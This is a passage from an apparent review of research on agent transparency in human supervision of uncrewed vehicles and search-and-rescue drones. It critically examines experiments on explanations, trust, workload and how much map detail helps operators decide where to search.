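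Average time to find the missing person can mislead when it leaves out operators who never find them. Suppose missions last up to 20 minutes. With display A, 30 of 36 operators find the hiker, after 11 minutes on average. With display B, 35 of 36 find her, after 12 minutes on average. Display A looks faster only because the average leaves out its six failures. Counting each failure as 20 minutes gives averages of 12.5 minutes for A and 12.2 for B. This still favors A, because those six searches would have gone on longer. Survival analysis, a set of methods for data in which some events have not happened yet, handles such cases better.

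Luck also affects time to find, because an operator with a poor plan may happen to fly over the hiker early. Experimenters can reduce its effect by also recording which segments the operator searched and adding up each flight's chance of success, calculated from the true terrain. An operator who covers four segments for a total chance of 0.42 has searched better than one who covers six for 0.35, whoever finds the hiker. Bjurling and colleagues also recorded how much the searched areas overlapped and how much of the time the drones were in use, which help explain why one search covers more ground than another.

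Researchers should record how each missed person was missed. The drone may never have flown over the person, the detection agent may have failed to flag them, or the operator may have rejected a correct flag. A display that explains detections could prevent the third kind of miss but not the first two, in which the agent never flagged the person. Researchers should also record which false alarms the operator accepted, because a ground team is sent to check a flagged boulder only if the operator accepts the flag.

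Checking flags also takes time and resources. If an operator sends the drone down to look at 12 flags and each check takes two minutes, the checks take 24 minutes. The low flight over Segment 7 takes the same time and has a 13 in 100 chance of finding the hiker. Experimenters should record the drone time, battery and ground-team time that operators use on checks, and how many checks changed a decision.

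### Speed against accuracy

People can usually decide faster if they accept more mistakes. Because of this speed-accuracy trade-off, a display's effect on decisions is hard to judge from speed or accuracy alone.

In the earlier example, an operator made 15 correct decisions out of 20 with display A and 17 with display B. Suppose each decision took 10 seconds with A and 18 with B. The reason line in B may have helped the operator tell good flights from bad ones, or the extra time alone may have improved their decisions. Comparing fast and slow decisions within display A would not show which, because people take longer over difficult cases. The experimenters could instead add a condition in which operators see display A and must wait 18 seconds before deciding. If they also get 17 right, the benefit came from the delay.

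A combined score can hide the trade-off between speed and accuracy. If a correct decision earns 10 points and one point is deducted for every 8 seconds taken, display A scores 150 − 25 = 125 and display B scores 170 − 45 = 125, although A produced faster decisions and B produced more correct ones. Which display scores higher depends on the time penalty chosen. B leads by 147.5 to 137.5 if a point is deducted every 16 seconds, and A leads by 100 to 80 if one is deducted every 4 seconds.

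Search teams need the times and the errors separately so they can weigh them for their own missions. Over 20 decisions, display B takes 160 seconds longer than display A. One wasted 24-minute flight takes nine times as long as that, so the slower display is probably worth it when the operator is choosing where to send a drone. The choice is harder when the drone has to hover while the operator reads, because every decision then uses battery that could be spent searching.

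## Results when an agent explains a recommended plan

Most experiments on explained recommendations have used military missions. Van de Merwe and colleagues class nine of the 17 studies in their review as military and none as search and rescue. The decisions are still much like the one about Segment 7. An agent proposes a plan for uncrewed vehicles, and the operator, who may know something the agent doesn't, accepts it or chooses another.

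### Choosing between two plans

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, asked people to defend a base with uncrewed vehicles on land, at sea and in the air. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as a second choice. Everyone completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first showed only the plan (level 1 of the SAT model). The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped chart of factors such as speed and sensor coverage. The third also showed uncertainties, for example by making part of the chart transparent and adding "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

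Plan A was wrong in three of the eight missions because the agent had not accounted for outside information, such as an intelligence report or what the commander wanted. Participants could catch these mistakes because some of the messages they received during the mission were relevant to the choice. A rescuer is in the same position when a missing hiker's brother phones to say that she had talked about seeing a lake.

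Bhaskara gives the rates at which participants accepted right plans and rejected wrong ones. The other figures in this table follow from those rates, with five right and three wrong recommendations per display:

| | Plan only | Plan and reasons | Plan, reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 55% | 67% | 81% |
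| Compliance | 64% | 67% | 63% |
| Correct decisions | 68% | 80% | 86% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.83 | 1.57 | 2.10 |

With the plan alone, participants made 68 percent of decisions correctly, not much better than the 63 percent they would have achieved by accepting every plan. When the agent gave reasons, they accepted more right plans and rejected more wrong ones. Adding uncertainty information made almost no difference to how often they accepted right plans but raised correct rejections by another 14 percentage points. Compliance hardly changed, so counting only acceptances would have hidden a large improvement in judgement.

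The agent was wrong unusually often, so part of the gain came from operators having so many mistakes to catch. If the agent were right 95 percent of the time, the rates for the fullest display would produce only about 89 percent correct decisions, compared with 95 percent from approving every flight. However, operators would probably accept more plans from a better agent.

Mercado and colleagues also report that trust increased with transparency. In Bhaskara's study, however, participants rated their trust in the agent's decisions and in its analysis of information separately, and only trust in its decisions differed between displays. It was higher with the fullest display than with the plan alone, while the display with reasons did not differ significantly from either. The researchers had expected trust in the agent's analysis to stay the same because that information was always accurate.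 Response time and workload did not change significantly.

In a later base-defence experiment, reported in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) found that fuller displays led to better decisions and better calibrated trust, with no significant increase in workload, but slower responses. They attribute the delay to the time it takes to process more information.

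Accounts of this work differ on what the three displays contained. According to Stowers and colleagues, the first gave basic information, the second added reasons and the third added uncertainty. Bhaskara, drawing on a 2016 paper by the team, says that all three gave reasons, the second added predictions, such as which vehicle would arrive first, and the third added uncertainty. The experiment would therefore show what reasons contribute if Stowers and colleagues are correct, but only what predictions and uncertainty add to reasons if Bhaskara is.

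The uncertainty messages in the 2016 version told participants that the agent did not know how long a search would take and that it assumed "the man will be found quickly." Stating such an assumption would be particularly useful in a rescue. A flight planner might assume that a hiker has stayed where she was, and an operator who has just heard about a fresh footprint would know that this is wrong. Participants were most accurate with these messages but rated that display the least usable of the three. Bhaskara notes that the paper gave no significance tests for either finding, so these results only hint that operators may dislike the information that helps them most.

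Newer experiments support transparency, but not every kind of uncertainty information. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had people manage uncrewed vehicles with an automated adviser. Transparency made them more accurate, but information about the adviser's confidence did not. The fog message in the 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues described a possible problem with a plan, which people could check against what they knew. A confidence rating gives them less to check, which may explain the difference.

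Tatasciore and colleagues also warn that transparency can bias people towards agreeing with advice. The table above shows no sign of this, as people accepted roughly the same share of plans with each display. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, a more recent experiment by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, again found that greater transparency improved accuracy.

### When more information made decisions worse

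The fullest display produced the best decisions in the base-defence experiments, but route-planning experiments by Wright and colleagues had less orderly results. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants guided a convoy of three vehicles while an agent suggested route changes. They also had to answer messages from headquarters and watch for threats. One group saw only the agent's suggestion, and a second also saw a reason, such as dense fog. A third saw the suggestion, the reason and the age of the report, which was shown ambiguously as "1 hour".

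In the first of two experiments, participants had information about events on their current route but not on the alternative. According to Bhaskara, those who saw only the reason for a suggestion accepted significantly fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw no reason or those who saw both the reason and the time. The group that saw both did not do significantly better than the group that saw no reason. The groups did not differ in how often they rejected correct suggestions.

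Trust followed almost the opposite pattern. The group given the clear reason accepted the fewest wrong suggestions, but it reported the lowest trust and rated its display the least usable. The group given the ambiguous time reported the highest trust, and the difference in trust between these two groups was significant. A design team that relied on questionnaires would therefore have chosen the display whose users accepted more of the agent's wrong suggestions.

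Participants in the second experiment had information about both routes, and the agent's reasons had little effect on their complacency. Individual differences had a larger effect. Wright and colleagues suggest that giving operators more information about the task may reduce some of the harm from a confusing explanation. It may also make a good explanation less useful. For example, if the map already marks the trees on Segment 7, explaining that trees would hide a hiker from 80 metres adds little.

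In two earlier experiments, which Bhaskara attributes to Wright and colleagues (2015), people chose routes for a simulated squad of soldiers and tried to save supplies. In the first, which display they saw made no difference to the supplies they used. The second added a robot that needed fuel and battery power. People who saw only colour-coded routes used the most fuel, those who also saw reasons used the least, and those who saw reasons and a chart of predicted consumption fell in between. Battery use did not differ, and participants took longer at each checkpoint with either display that included reasons.

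The evidence that predictions do harm is weak, because it comes from one resource in one of two experiments. But these results and those of the convoy experiment make it hard to believe that decisions simply improve with more information, or that they worsen past some fixed amount. The content of the added information is a better explanation, since it showed people a possible weakness in the plan in the base-defence experiment and was a number they could easily misread in the convoy experiment.

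### Watching a robot without making decisions

Studies of a robotic mule that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers used a simpler test, in which participants only watched the robot and answered questions. These studies can show whether a display improves trust and situation awareness, but not whether it leads to better decisions about an agent's advice.

The first was *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), which randomly assigned 45 students to three displays, 15 to each. The first display showed the robot's battery, mechanical condition, sensors and communications as green, yellow or red icons. The second added zones on the map that could help or hinder the robot, such as rough ground or areas with radio jamming. The third also showed the predicted state of the robot's resources at the end of the route and used opacity to mark uncertain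 zones. Everyone watched the same six scenarios.

The students completed an 11-item trust scale, with a maximum of 77 points, before and after the task:

| Display | Trust before | Trust after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status only | 54.6 | 52.7 | −1.9 |
| Status and zones | 57.2 | 60.7 | +3.5 |
| Status, zones, predictions and uncertainty | 61.5 | 60.1 | −1.4 |

The change in trust differed between displays (p = 0.045), but no pair of displays differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. A second trust scale showed no such effect (p = 0.677).

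*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), a two-page paper on what appears to be the same experiment, reported higher trust among people who received more transparency information. The final averages fit this, but the group with the fullest display both started and finished about seven points above the group with the plainest one, so the display probably did not cause the difference.

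On a situation awareness question about why the robot's resources had fallen, students with the plainest display, which did not show the answer, scored 31 percent, while the other groups scored 86 and 79 percent. Boyce and colleagues judged such questions unfair and removed them from the main comparison. On the four remaining questions, the groups averaged 78, 78 and 76 percent. A combined test still found a significant difference between the groups, but no single question showed one after correction, and the averages give no sign that more information helped.

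Bhaskara describes a 2016 experiment by Selkowitz and colleagues that separated predictions from uncertainty. The first of four displays gave basic information, and the others successively added reasons, predictions and uncertainty. When predictions were added, participants were more aware of the robot's reasoning than with reasons alone. They were also more aware of its likely outcomes, and trusted it more, than with either of the two plainer displays. The questions about outcomes may have favoured displays that showed predictions, but this would not explain the greater awareness of the robot's reasoning.

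The display with uncertainty did not differ significantly from any of the others. Bhaskara takes this as evidence that too much information may overwhelm operators, but people did not do significantly worse with uncertainty than with predictions alone. The experiment shows a benefit from predictions but does not establish whether adding uncertainty helps or harms.

Van de Merwe and colleagues report that, in a 2020 study of the robot, explaining the factors behind the information on its main display did not improve situation awareness. The explanations also made no difference to workload or to how well participants spotted targets in the surroundings.

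### A helicopter crew with its own drones

Brand and Schulte (2021) describe another military application, in which a helicopter crew has to fly the aircraft and direct several drones from the cockpit. An agent acts as an additional crew member. It estimates the crew's current and future workload and adjusts how much it helps. Pilots could find this confusing, because the agent may sometimes take over a task and sometimes leave it to them.

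Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) tested a more transparent version of this kind of agent in *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*. Its symbols showed which events had led it to intervene, what it predicted and how certain it was. Van de Merwe and colleagues report that participants had to check proposed drone missions against constraints they had received earlier. With the added information, participants checked the plans faster and gave better answers when the researchers paused the simulation to test their awareness. They did not rate their own awareness higher or report a higher workload.

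This result is promising for search teams, whose operators may also have to check a flight plan while doing another task. But the display showed reasons, predictions and uncertainty together, so any of them could have produced the benefit. The review also does not list the participants in its helicopter study as subject-matter experts.

*Design And Experimental Validation Of Transparent Behavior For A Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent* describes a related experiment in which the agent communicated in a more human-like way. Situation awareness improved, and people found the agent more intelligent. Better awareness is useful in itself, but an agent that seems more intelligent than it is could make operators less inclined to check a bad plan.

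### Trust from a good record and trust from good reasons

Operators may trust an agent because it has usually been right or because they can see how it works. Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass tried to separate these two sources of trust in *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction* (2020). Their 32 participants worked with a simulated swarm whose reliability and transparency varied.

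Trust based on the swarm's reliability and trust based on its transparency were both associated with greater reliance on the swarm and faster responses. When the swarm was wrong, participants whose trust came from reliability made fewer correct rejections, while those whose trust came from transparency made more. Eloy and colleagues, summarising the experiment, also report that reliability-based trust increased reliance more than transparency-based trust did.

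Two operators might both rate their trust in a flight planner at 80 out of 100 after it has been right 49 times in a row. An operator who trusts it because of that record has little reason to examine the fiftieth flight, while one who trusts it because its reasons have matched the terrain each time is more likely to notice when they stop matching.

Hussein and colleagues conclude that transparency is necessary when people share in a swarm's decisions, especially when the swarm is highly reliable. This seems right for operators whose job is to catch rare mistakes. But the study found only a correlation between the source of trust and correct rejections. People who read explanations carefully may both trust a transparent agent more and notice more of its mistakes. If so, raising a careless reader's trust would not help them notice more mistakes.

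### Where the 17 studies agree

Van de Merwe and colleagues sort their 17 studies by what the participants had to do. Some responded to an agent's proposals, some supervised an agent and stepped in when necessary, and some only watched. The findings, counted by study, are as follows:

| Operator's task | Studies | Decisions and other performance | Workload | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
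| Responding to proposals | 6 | More accurate in three; response times went both ways | No change in any study that measured it | One study, with conflicting measures |
| Supervising and stepping in | 5 | Mostly better, but worse in one nuclear experiment | Lower in three, higher in one | Better in three, no change in one |
| Watching only | 6 | Very little evidence | Lower in one, longer eye fixations in one, otherwise no change | Better in one, no change in three |

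The findings are most consistent on how accurately operators decide about proposals, the task closest to approving a search flight. The published results of Mercado and colleagues and of Stowers and colleagues match the review on this point and on response time, which rose only in the Stowers experiment.

The review's summary of situation awareness goes further than its evidence. In the abstract, van de Merwe and colleagues report a promising effect on awareness when people respond to proposals. In the body of the paper, they explain that only one study of this kind measured awareness, with one measure showing an improvement and another showing none, and that this is not enough for a conclusion.

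The review also found no study in which transparency made decisions about proposals less accurate. This is partly because of which studies it covered. It excluded technical reports, and it does not describe the convoy task, in which adding ambiguous information removed the benefit of giving a good reason. The review shows that transparency often helps, but it therefore probably understates how easily a badly chosen message can undo that benefit.

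The nuclear experiments show that the location of the information can matter too. Licensed control-room operators worked faster and reported that their tasks were less demanding when the display put information about the automation's activity next to the equipment concerned. In another experiment, an agent ran much of the plant and separate screens showed its activities. These screens did not reduce workload, and operators detected fewer problems in the plant. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators could not watch both the agent and the plant. The experiments also differed in how much the agent did, so the separate screens may not be the only cause of the different results. Still, a search team would be wise to show the reason for a flight beside the flight on the same monitor.

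All 17 studies added information cumulatively, so they provide little evidence on whether operators could skip a level. Only four studies used experts in the job, none of whom were search-and-rescue drone operators.

### Does transparency add to workload?

Mercado and colleagues conclude that transparency can improve performance "without additional costs," and van de Merwe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for agents that make proposals. An explanation could plausibly save operators at least as much effort as it takes to read, since without one they would have to work out for themselves why the agent recommends searching a hillside when the hiker is more likely to be in the wood.

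Of the 17 studies, four found lower workload with more transparency in at least one experiment, and two found an increase. Neither increase is clear evidence of greater mental effort. In one study, people looked at the display for longer, which could simply mean that there was more to look at. In the other, the overall workload score rose mainly because participants rated physical demand higher, and the researchers thought participants might have treated the extra reading as physical work.

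Eloy and colleagues expected explanations to reduce mental demand, on the theory that people find it tiring to decide whether to trust an agent that gives no reasons. In their experiment with pairs of students, they found no increase in mental demand and no measurable reduction. The less communicative agent harmed trust between the two students in each pair, an effect that experiments with a single operator cannot detect.

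Other results suggest that transparency can also slow operators or add to their workload. Stowers and colleagues found slower responses, and participants in one of the soldier-route experiments took longer at each checkpoint. Mercado and colleagues contrast their findings with earlier research in which transparency improved performance but increased workload and response time. Eloy and colleagues suggest that complex visualisations may add work while short explanations need not, which could explain some of the disagreement.

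The larger problem is that many of the studies could not have detected a modest increase. The squad-robot experiment by Boyce and colleagues provides enough figures to check. Average workload on the 100-point NASA scale was 38.1 with the plainest display, 37.2 with the second and 41.4 with the fullest, which the researchers correctly reported as no significant difference. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 17 points. With 15 people per group, the standard error of the difference between two groups is

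17.2 × √(2/15) ≈ 6.3 points

and the 95 percent confidence interval for the fullest display compared with the plainest runs from about −9 to +16. The display may have reduced workload by nine points or increased it by 16. With this design, the researchers had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 18 points or more. Detecting a five-point difference would have taken around 190 people per display.

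Mercado and colleagues had each person use every display, which gives a more precise comparison, but their nonsignificant result does not establish equal workload either. Van de Merwe and colleagues could only count results, not calculate a combined estimate, because some studies reported few or no statistics. Counting treats a small study that could not detect an increase the same as a large one that ruled it out.

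The evidence suggests that giving a short, clear reason for a plan is unlikely to raise workload by much. A five-point rise remains possible, and would matter to a team already handling radio calls and several video feeds. The evidence that reasons improve decisions is stronger than the evidence that they do so without adding workload.

### Advice for an operator with six drones

A newer experiment did use search and rescue, but it tested advice rather than explanation. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) built a simulated town in which one person had 20 minutes to find 18 to 20 targets with six drones. The drones searched their assigned areas in parallel lines and flagged possible sightings of people. The operator had to confirm or reject each detection and help drones that got stuck.

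The advising agent monitored the mission and recommended up to three actions, such as dealing with a particular detection, freeing a stuck drone or changing the detector's confidence threshold for raising an alarm. To rank these actions, the researchers first recorded people doing the task without advice. They then generated about 1,000 artificial missions by varying those people's actions, and trained a model on the results to predict how useful each action would be later in the mission.

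In a second group, apparently of 20 people, each person completed two missions with the agent and two without. Half used the agent first. With the agent, they found 20 percent more targets and searched 26.2 percent more of the area. The area result is strong (p = 0.002). The target result is less certain because it comes from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. The p-value of 0.04 would be about 0.08 in the usual two-sided test.

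Operators changed the search settings an average of 2.25 times without advice and 6.75 times with it, and 4.25 of those 6.75 changes were directly due to the agent. Operators busy with alerts may have neglected the settings until the advice reminded them. The agent could therefore have helped by directing their attention, even if they did not know how it chose its advice.

Overall workload was almost the same with the agent (57.5) as without it (58.9). The separate ratings changed more, with participants feeling more successful with the agent but reporting more physical demand (28.4 compared with 22.3). Barr and colleagues conclude that the agent did not substantially change the task's mental demands, but they give no confidence interval for the difference. Participants also estimated that they could manage 7.5 drones with the agent and 6.8 without it, though nobody tested them with more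 than six.

These results cannot show an effect of explanation, because the two conditions differed in whether people received advice. The interface included some explanations with its alerts, and a questionnaire asked whether they helped, but the researchers did not compare missions with and without them. They also did not deliberately include wrong recommendations, so the study cannot show whether operators knew when to ignore the agent.

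A follow-up study could give all operators the same advice and vary only whether they see the reason for it. One group would see "Raise the detection threshold in the park," and another would also see "14 of the last 15 alarms there were false." In some missions, the advice would be wrong because a witness had just seen the missing person in the park, and with a higher threshold the system might not alert the operator to her. If the second group followed good advice as often as the first but rejected bad advice more often, the improvement would come from the explanation.

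## Results when a search map shows more detail

A lost-person model can help someone decide which segments to search first, before anyone approves a flight. A display can show the model's estimate in coarse or fine detail. In 2023, Wang compared four levels of detail in a simulated wilderness search. She concluded that adding detail made the model seem clearer up to a point, then less clear. The experiment shows fairly convincingly that the least detailed map served people badly. The evidence that a map can show too much is weaker, partly because the four maps differed in more than their detail.

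### Four maps and five rounds

Twenty-five students took part online, in sessions of about an hour and a half. After one practice mission, each completed four missions directing four search teams. Each mission had up to five rounds. In each round, the students sent each team to a segment, confirmed the assignment, and learned whether the teams had found nothing, a clue or the missing person. They could therefore search at most 20 segments per mission. All the teams were equally fast and thorough.

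Each mission used a different map, and Wang varied the order between students. All four maps represented an agent-based lost-person model, which simulates many possible walks:

- **Rings (least detail):** four circles around the initial planning point, as in the ring model.
- **Shaded segments:** one colour per search segment, stronger where the probability of area was higher.
- **Heat map:** colour that varied across the whole area, so that likely spots stood out within a segment.
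- **Trajectories (most detail):** the simulated walks themselves, drawn as lines.

After each mission, the students answered six questions about how well they understood the model, six about how much they trusted it, and the raw TLX workload questionnaire. Wang compared the maps in pairs, with a Bonferroni-corrected significance threshold of 0.008.

| Median | Rings | Shaded segments | Heat map | Trajectories | Pairs that differed after correction |
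|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived transparency (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5 | Rings below the other three; trajectories below the heat map |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 3.33 | 5 | 5.17 | 5.33 | Rings below the other three |
| Time per round | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.56 | Trajectories above the other three |

Wang also scored compliance from 0 to 1. The median was 0.27 with rings, 0.72 with the heat map and 0.69 with trajectories. Compliance was significantly lower with rings than with either of the other two.

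The closest measure of search success is the number of rounds students took to find the person. Wang gave a score of six to anyone who had not succeeded after five rounds. The median was six with rings and three with trajectories, so at least 13 of the 25 students never found the person when using rings, and at least 13 did so within three rounds when using trajectories. The overall test across the four maps narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Rings also differed from trajectories (p = 0.015) and from the heat map (p = 0.028) in direct comparisons, but neither result met the corrected significance threshold.

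Wang writes in her abstract that the most detailed map, which showed trajectories, produced the highest decision accuracy and intermediate trust. No test confirms the accuracy claim, and the results don't show that trajectories led to faster finds than the heat map or shaded segments. Median trust was actually highest with trajectories, though not significantly higher than with either of the other two.

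The extra time per round is better established. If the figures are in minutes, students took about 34 seconds to place four teams with trajectories and about 25 with the other maps. Wang interprets this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, but a student who found the person in fewer rounds could spend less time deciding overall, since three rounds at 34 seconds take 102 seconds and five at 25 seconds take 125. In a real search, the extra nine seconds would matter very little because a ground team may need four hours to cover one segment.

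### Scoring compliance with a map

Wang's compliance index measures how closely each assignment followed the model's ranking of the segments. For each segment a student chose,

compliance = probability of the chosen segment ÷ highest probability among the segments still available

The chosen segment counts as available, so the score cannot exceed 1. Suppose three segments have probabilities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A student who chooses the 0.20 segment first scores 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67. Choosing the 0.30 segment next and the 0.10 segment last scores 1 each time, because no better segment is left. The student's score for the mission is the average of the three scores, 0.89.

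The index is more informative than a yes or no, because a near miss scores better than a wild guess. But it can penalise choices that make no difference to the search. Suppose a student sends four teams to the four most likely segments, with probabilities of 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Placing the teams in that order scores 1. If the software scores teams in the order the student places them, starting with the least likely segment scores only 0.54, although the same teams go to the same places.

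A student can also lose points for sensibly following a clue. If a team finds a footprint beside a segment that the model ranked tenth, searching that segment next may be the best decision, but it scores badly unless the software updates the probabilities.

Rings pose a more basic problem because the index compares each choice with the probabilities of individual segments, which rings do not show. Sava, Twardy and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Lost Person Behavior Models*, point out that planners have to divide a ring's probability by its area before comparing places. In their table for hikers in temperate mountains, searchers found 25 percent of people within 0.7 miles of the initial planning point and 50 percent within 1.9 miles. The inner circle and the band around it each contain 25 percent of cases, but the circle covers about 1.5 square miles, or 25 segments of 40 acres, and the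 band about 9.8 square miles, or 157 segments. The average probability is therefore about 1 percent for a segment in the circle and about 0.16 percent for one in the band.

A student who saw "25 percent" for both areas could easily have treated them as equally good places to search. Even a student who did the division would have had no reason to prefer any of the 25 inner segments to the others. The model distinguishes between these segments because its simulated walkers respond to the terrain.

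A student could follow the rings perfectly and still get a low compliance score. Suppose the inner circle holds five segments with model probabilities of 0.15, 0.05, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01, and no segment outside it has a probability above 0.15. A student who picks at random within the circle scores 0.33 on average for the first choice. The median of 0.27 with rings therefore doesn't prove that students rejected the model's advice, because the screen didn't show most of it.

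The result for shaded segments doesn't fully fit this explanation. That map displayed exactly what the index measured, so students could have scored close to 1 by always choosing the strongest colours. Yet compliance was not significantly higher with shaded segments than with rings. The shades may have been too similar to rank, or students may have relied on the terrain or the clues. The sample of 25 people may also have been too small to reveal a real difference.

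Students who complied more tended to need fewer rounds (a correlation of −0.54), which suggests that the model was a good guide in these missions. The result does not cover the case that matters most for calibrated trust, when the map is wrong. Wang acknowledges that she did not study calibration and recommends varying the model's reliability in future experiments.

### Rating the model after a failed search

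The students rated the model after each mission, when they knew whether they had found the person. For one trust question, they rated how well the model predicted the person's location. With rings, more than half had just failed to find the person, so they had an obvious reason to give a low rating whatever they thought of the display. Collecting the ratings before the teams reported back would have avoided this.

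The correlations fit this explanation. Students who needed more rounds reported lower trust (−0.55), lower perceived transparency (−0.46) and higher workload (0.77). But the 100 missions came from only 25 people, and Wang's analysis treats each mission as an independent observation, so the p-values overstate the certainty of these correlations. The correlations also don't establish cause, since a poor map could lead to both a failed search and a justified complaint about the map.

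Trust was low with rings and about equally high with the other three maps. Another explanation, Wang suggests, is that people take any reasonable disclosure as a sign of goodwill, so a little information is enough to produce most of the trust. This is possible, but the rings also provided some information, and trust was still low. A simpler explanation is that the other three maps all helped students decide where to send the teams.

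Wang also concludes that perceived transparency is more sensitive to detail than trust is, because trajectories scored significantly lower than the heat map on transparency but not on trust. To support this, she would have needed to test whether the change in transparency was larger than the change in trust. The two sets of ratings were strongly correlated (0.81).

### The transparency paradox

Wang presents the drop in perceived transparency, from 5.8 with the heat map to 5 with trajectories, as the first empirical evidence for the transparency paradox. The idea comes from a theoretical article about organisations, *Managing Opacity* (Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi, 2016), which distinguishes visibility from transparency. Information is visible if someone has recorded it, approved its release and made it accessible. An organisation can make more information visible and still leave outsiders less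 able to follow how it reached a decision.

The trajectory map is similar in that it showed all the information about where the simulated walkers went, but students had to work to see the overall pattern. The difference between the two maps was statistically significant (p = 0.003), so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but this does not settle whether too much detail reduced understanding.

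After correction, the heat map scored significantly higher than trajectories on only one of the six transparency questions, which asked whether it was easy to notice how the person's likely location was distributed over the area. Students' ratings of the two displays did not differ significantly on whether they understood what the model showed or why it looked as it did. Trajectories were apparently harder to read as a map of probabilities, but there is little sign that they left students more confused about the model.

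The form of the map changed along with the detail. Wang concedes that she could not fully separate the two, and that the heat map may simply have been more attractive. A line also conveys different information from a patch of colour, because it shows that a simulated walker passed through a segment, not that the walker is there now. If 60 of 100 walkers cross a meadow on the way to a valley and only five stop in the meadow, the meadow fills with lines but has a probability of area of 0.05. The lines also show how the model works, so they partly explain its reasoning.

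The improvement from rings to the other maps is also not clearly an effect of detail, because the rings left out the probabilities students needed to choose between segments. Two of the other maps showed these probabilities in colour, and the third required students to work them out from lines. Those differences could explain the rise and fall without any general rule about how much detail people can absorb. Students still rated the most detailed map well above the rings, so the added detail did not make it opaque.

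Other research suggests that a display can show too many forecasts. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) describes earlier work in which trust in COVID-19 forecasts rose as the display included more models, then levelled off and even fell as the display became more complex. This comes closer to changing only the amount of information shown, but it concerns trust, which did not fall in Wang's experiment.

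*Striking a Balance* (2024) tested intermediate amounts of detail directly, in two online experiments with 695 and 389 people. Participants used charts of real forecasts to predict deaths from an unnamed disease. Some saw every forecast as a separate line, some saw a statistical summary, and some saw eight lines, one from each of eight clusters of forecasts grouped by final value. The eight-line display was best for accurate predictions and left people least surprised by the outcome, but it was not best on every measure, and more heavily summarised displays may have been better for trust. In the first experiment, the researchers added the eight-line display seven weeks after testing the others, so its participants may have differed from the rest.

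A similar selection could make a trajectory map easier to read. Designers could group the simulated walks by where they end and draw one from each group, labelled with the group's share of all the walks. Eight lines with labels such as "22 in 100" or "6 in 100" would show the main routes without covering the terrain. A method for charts may not work on maps, but it is easy to test.

A better test of the paradox would vary the detail but keep the form of the display constant. Three groups of operators could see coloured maps from the same model, with blocks of 16 hectares for one group, four for another and one for the third. A separate comparison could use 8, 50 or 500 trajectories. *Seeing Through the Forecast Clutter* (2026) notes that researchers still know little about how people perceive the distribution behind a display of many forecasts. Experimenters should ask operators which segment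 has the highest probability and how much higher it is than the next, as well as whether the map was clear. Fewer correct answers with smaller blocks or more trajectories would be much stronger evidence that detail itself was the problem.

### Fitting the map to the decision

Shaded segments have an advantage for assigning teams because the operator has to choose segments, and each one has a single colour on the map. With a heat map, the operator has to judge the total colour inside a boundary, and with trajectories they have to estimate how many walkers are likely to be there. Students rated mental demand at 2 with shaded segments, 3 with rings and 3 with trajectories. Shaded segments differed significantly from each of the other two.

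The effect on overall workload is less clear. Workload differed across the four maps (p = 0.033), but after correction only rings (median 2.67) and shaded segments (median 1.83) differed significantly from each other. Wang's dissertation reports that rings, the heat map and trajectories produced similar workloads, all significantly higher than shaded segments. A shorter conference paper on the same experiment reports that the heat map, trajectories and shaded segments all produced lower workloads than rings. The test results support neither grouping, and the heat map and trajectories may have fallen between the other two. The two accounts also give different correlations between workload and time per round, 0.16 in the dissertation and 0.50 in the conference paper.

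One of the workload ratings adds to the uncertainty. Students' median rating of their own performance was 2 with rings and 6 with trajectories. On the standard form, a high number means poor performance, but many students failed with rings, so they probably used high numbers to mean success. Unless Wang reversed those ratings before averaging, they made trajectories look more demanding and rings less so.

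Even if shaded segments reduce mental effort, they may not help teams find the missing person sooner. When every team is equally good and searches a whole segment, the best plan for one round is to search the four segments with the highest probabilities. Shaded segments make that plan easy to follow, but a patient operator could work out the same plan from a heat map with more effort.

A clue can make the simpler map less useful. Suppose that, of 100 simulated walks, 18 end in a segment beside a road and 12 in a segment beside a lake. The shaded map shows probabilities of 0.18 and 0.12, so the operator would search the road segment first. A team then finds the missing person's glove on a footbridge that 15 of the walkers crossed, nine of whom ended up at the lake and one at the road. Among those 15 walks, the probability is 0.60 for the lake and 0.07 for the road. An operator with the trajectory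 map can trace the lines onward from the bridge and see that most end at the lake, but one whose shaded map hasn't changed would still send the next team to the road. If the software recalculated the shaded map after every clue, which Wang says this type of model can do, it would show the lake as more likely, and the operator might not need the lines.

Shaded segments also make it harder to notice a faulty model. If simulated walkers cross a flooded river, an operator who can see their trajectories can spot the mistake, but a shaded map shows only a strong colour on the far bank. The simpler map may therefore save some of the effort that an operator should spend checking it.

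The best amount of detail also depends on the next decision. In Wang's second experiment, in which a drone followed a continuous path, a similar segment map produced the least trust. The reverse problem appeared in a study of Swedish search professionals, who had a detailed map but no decision to use it for.

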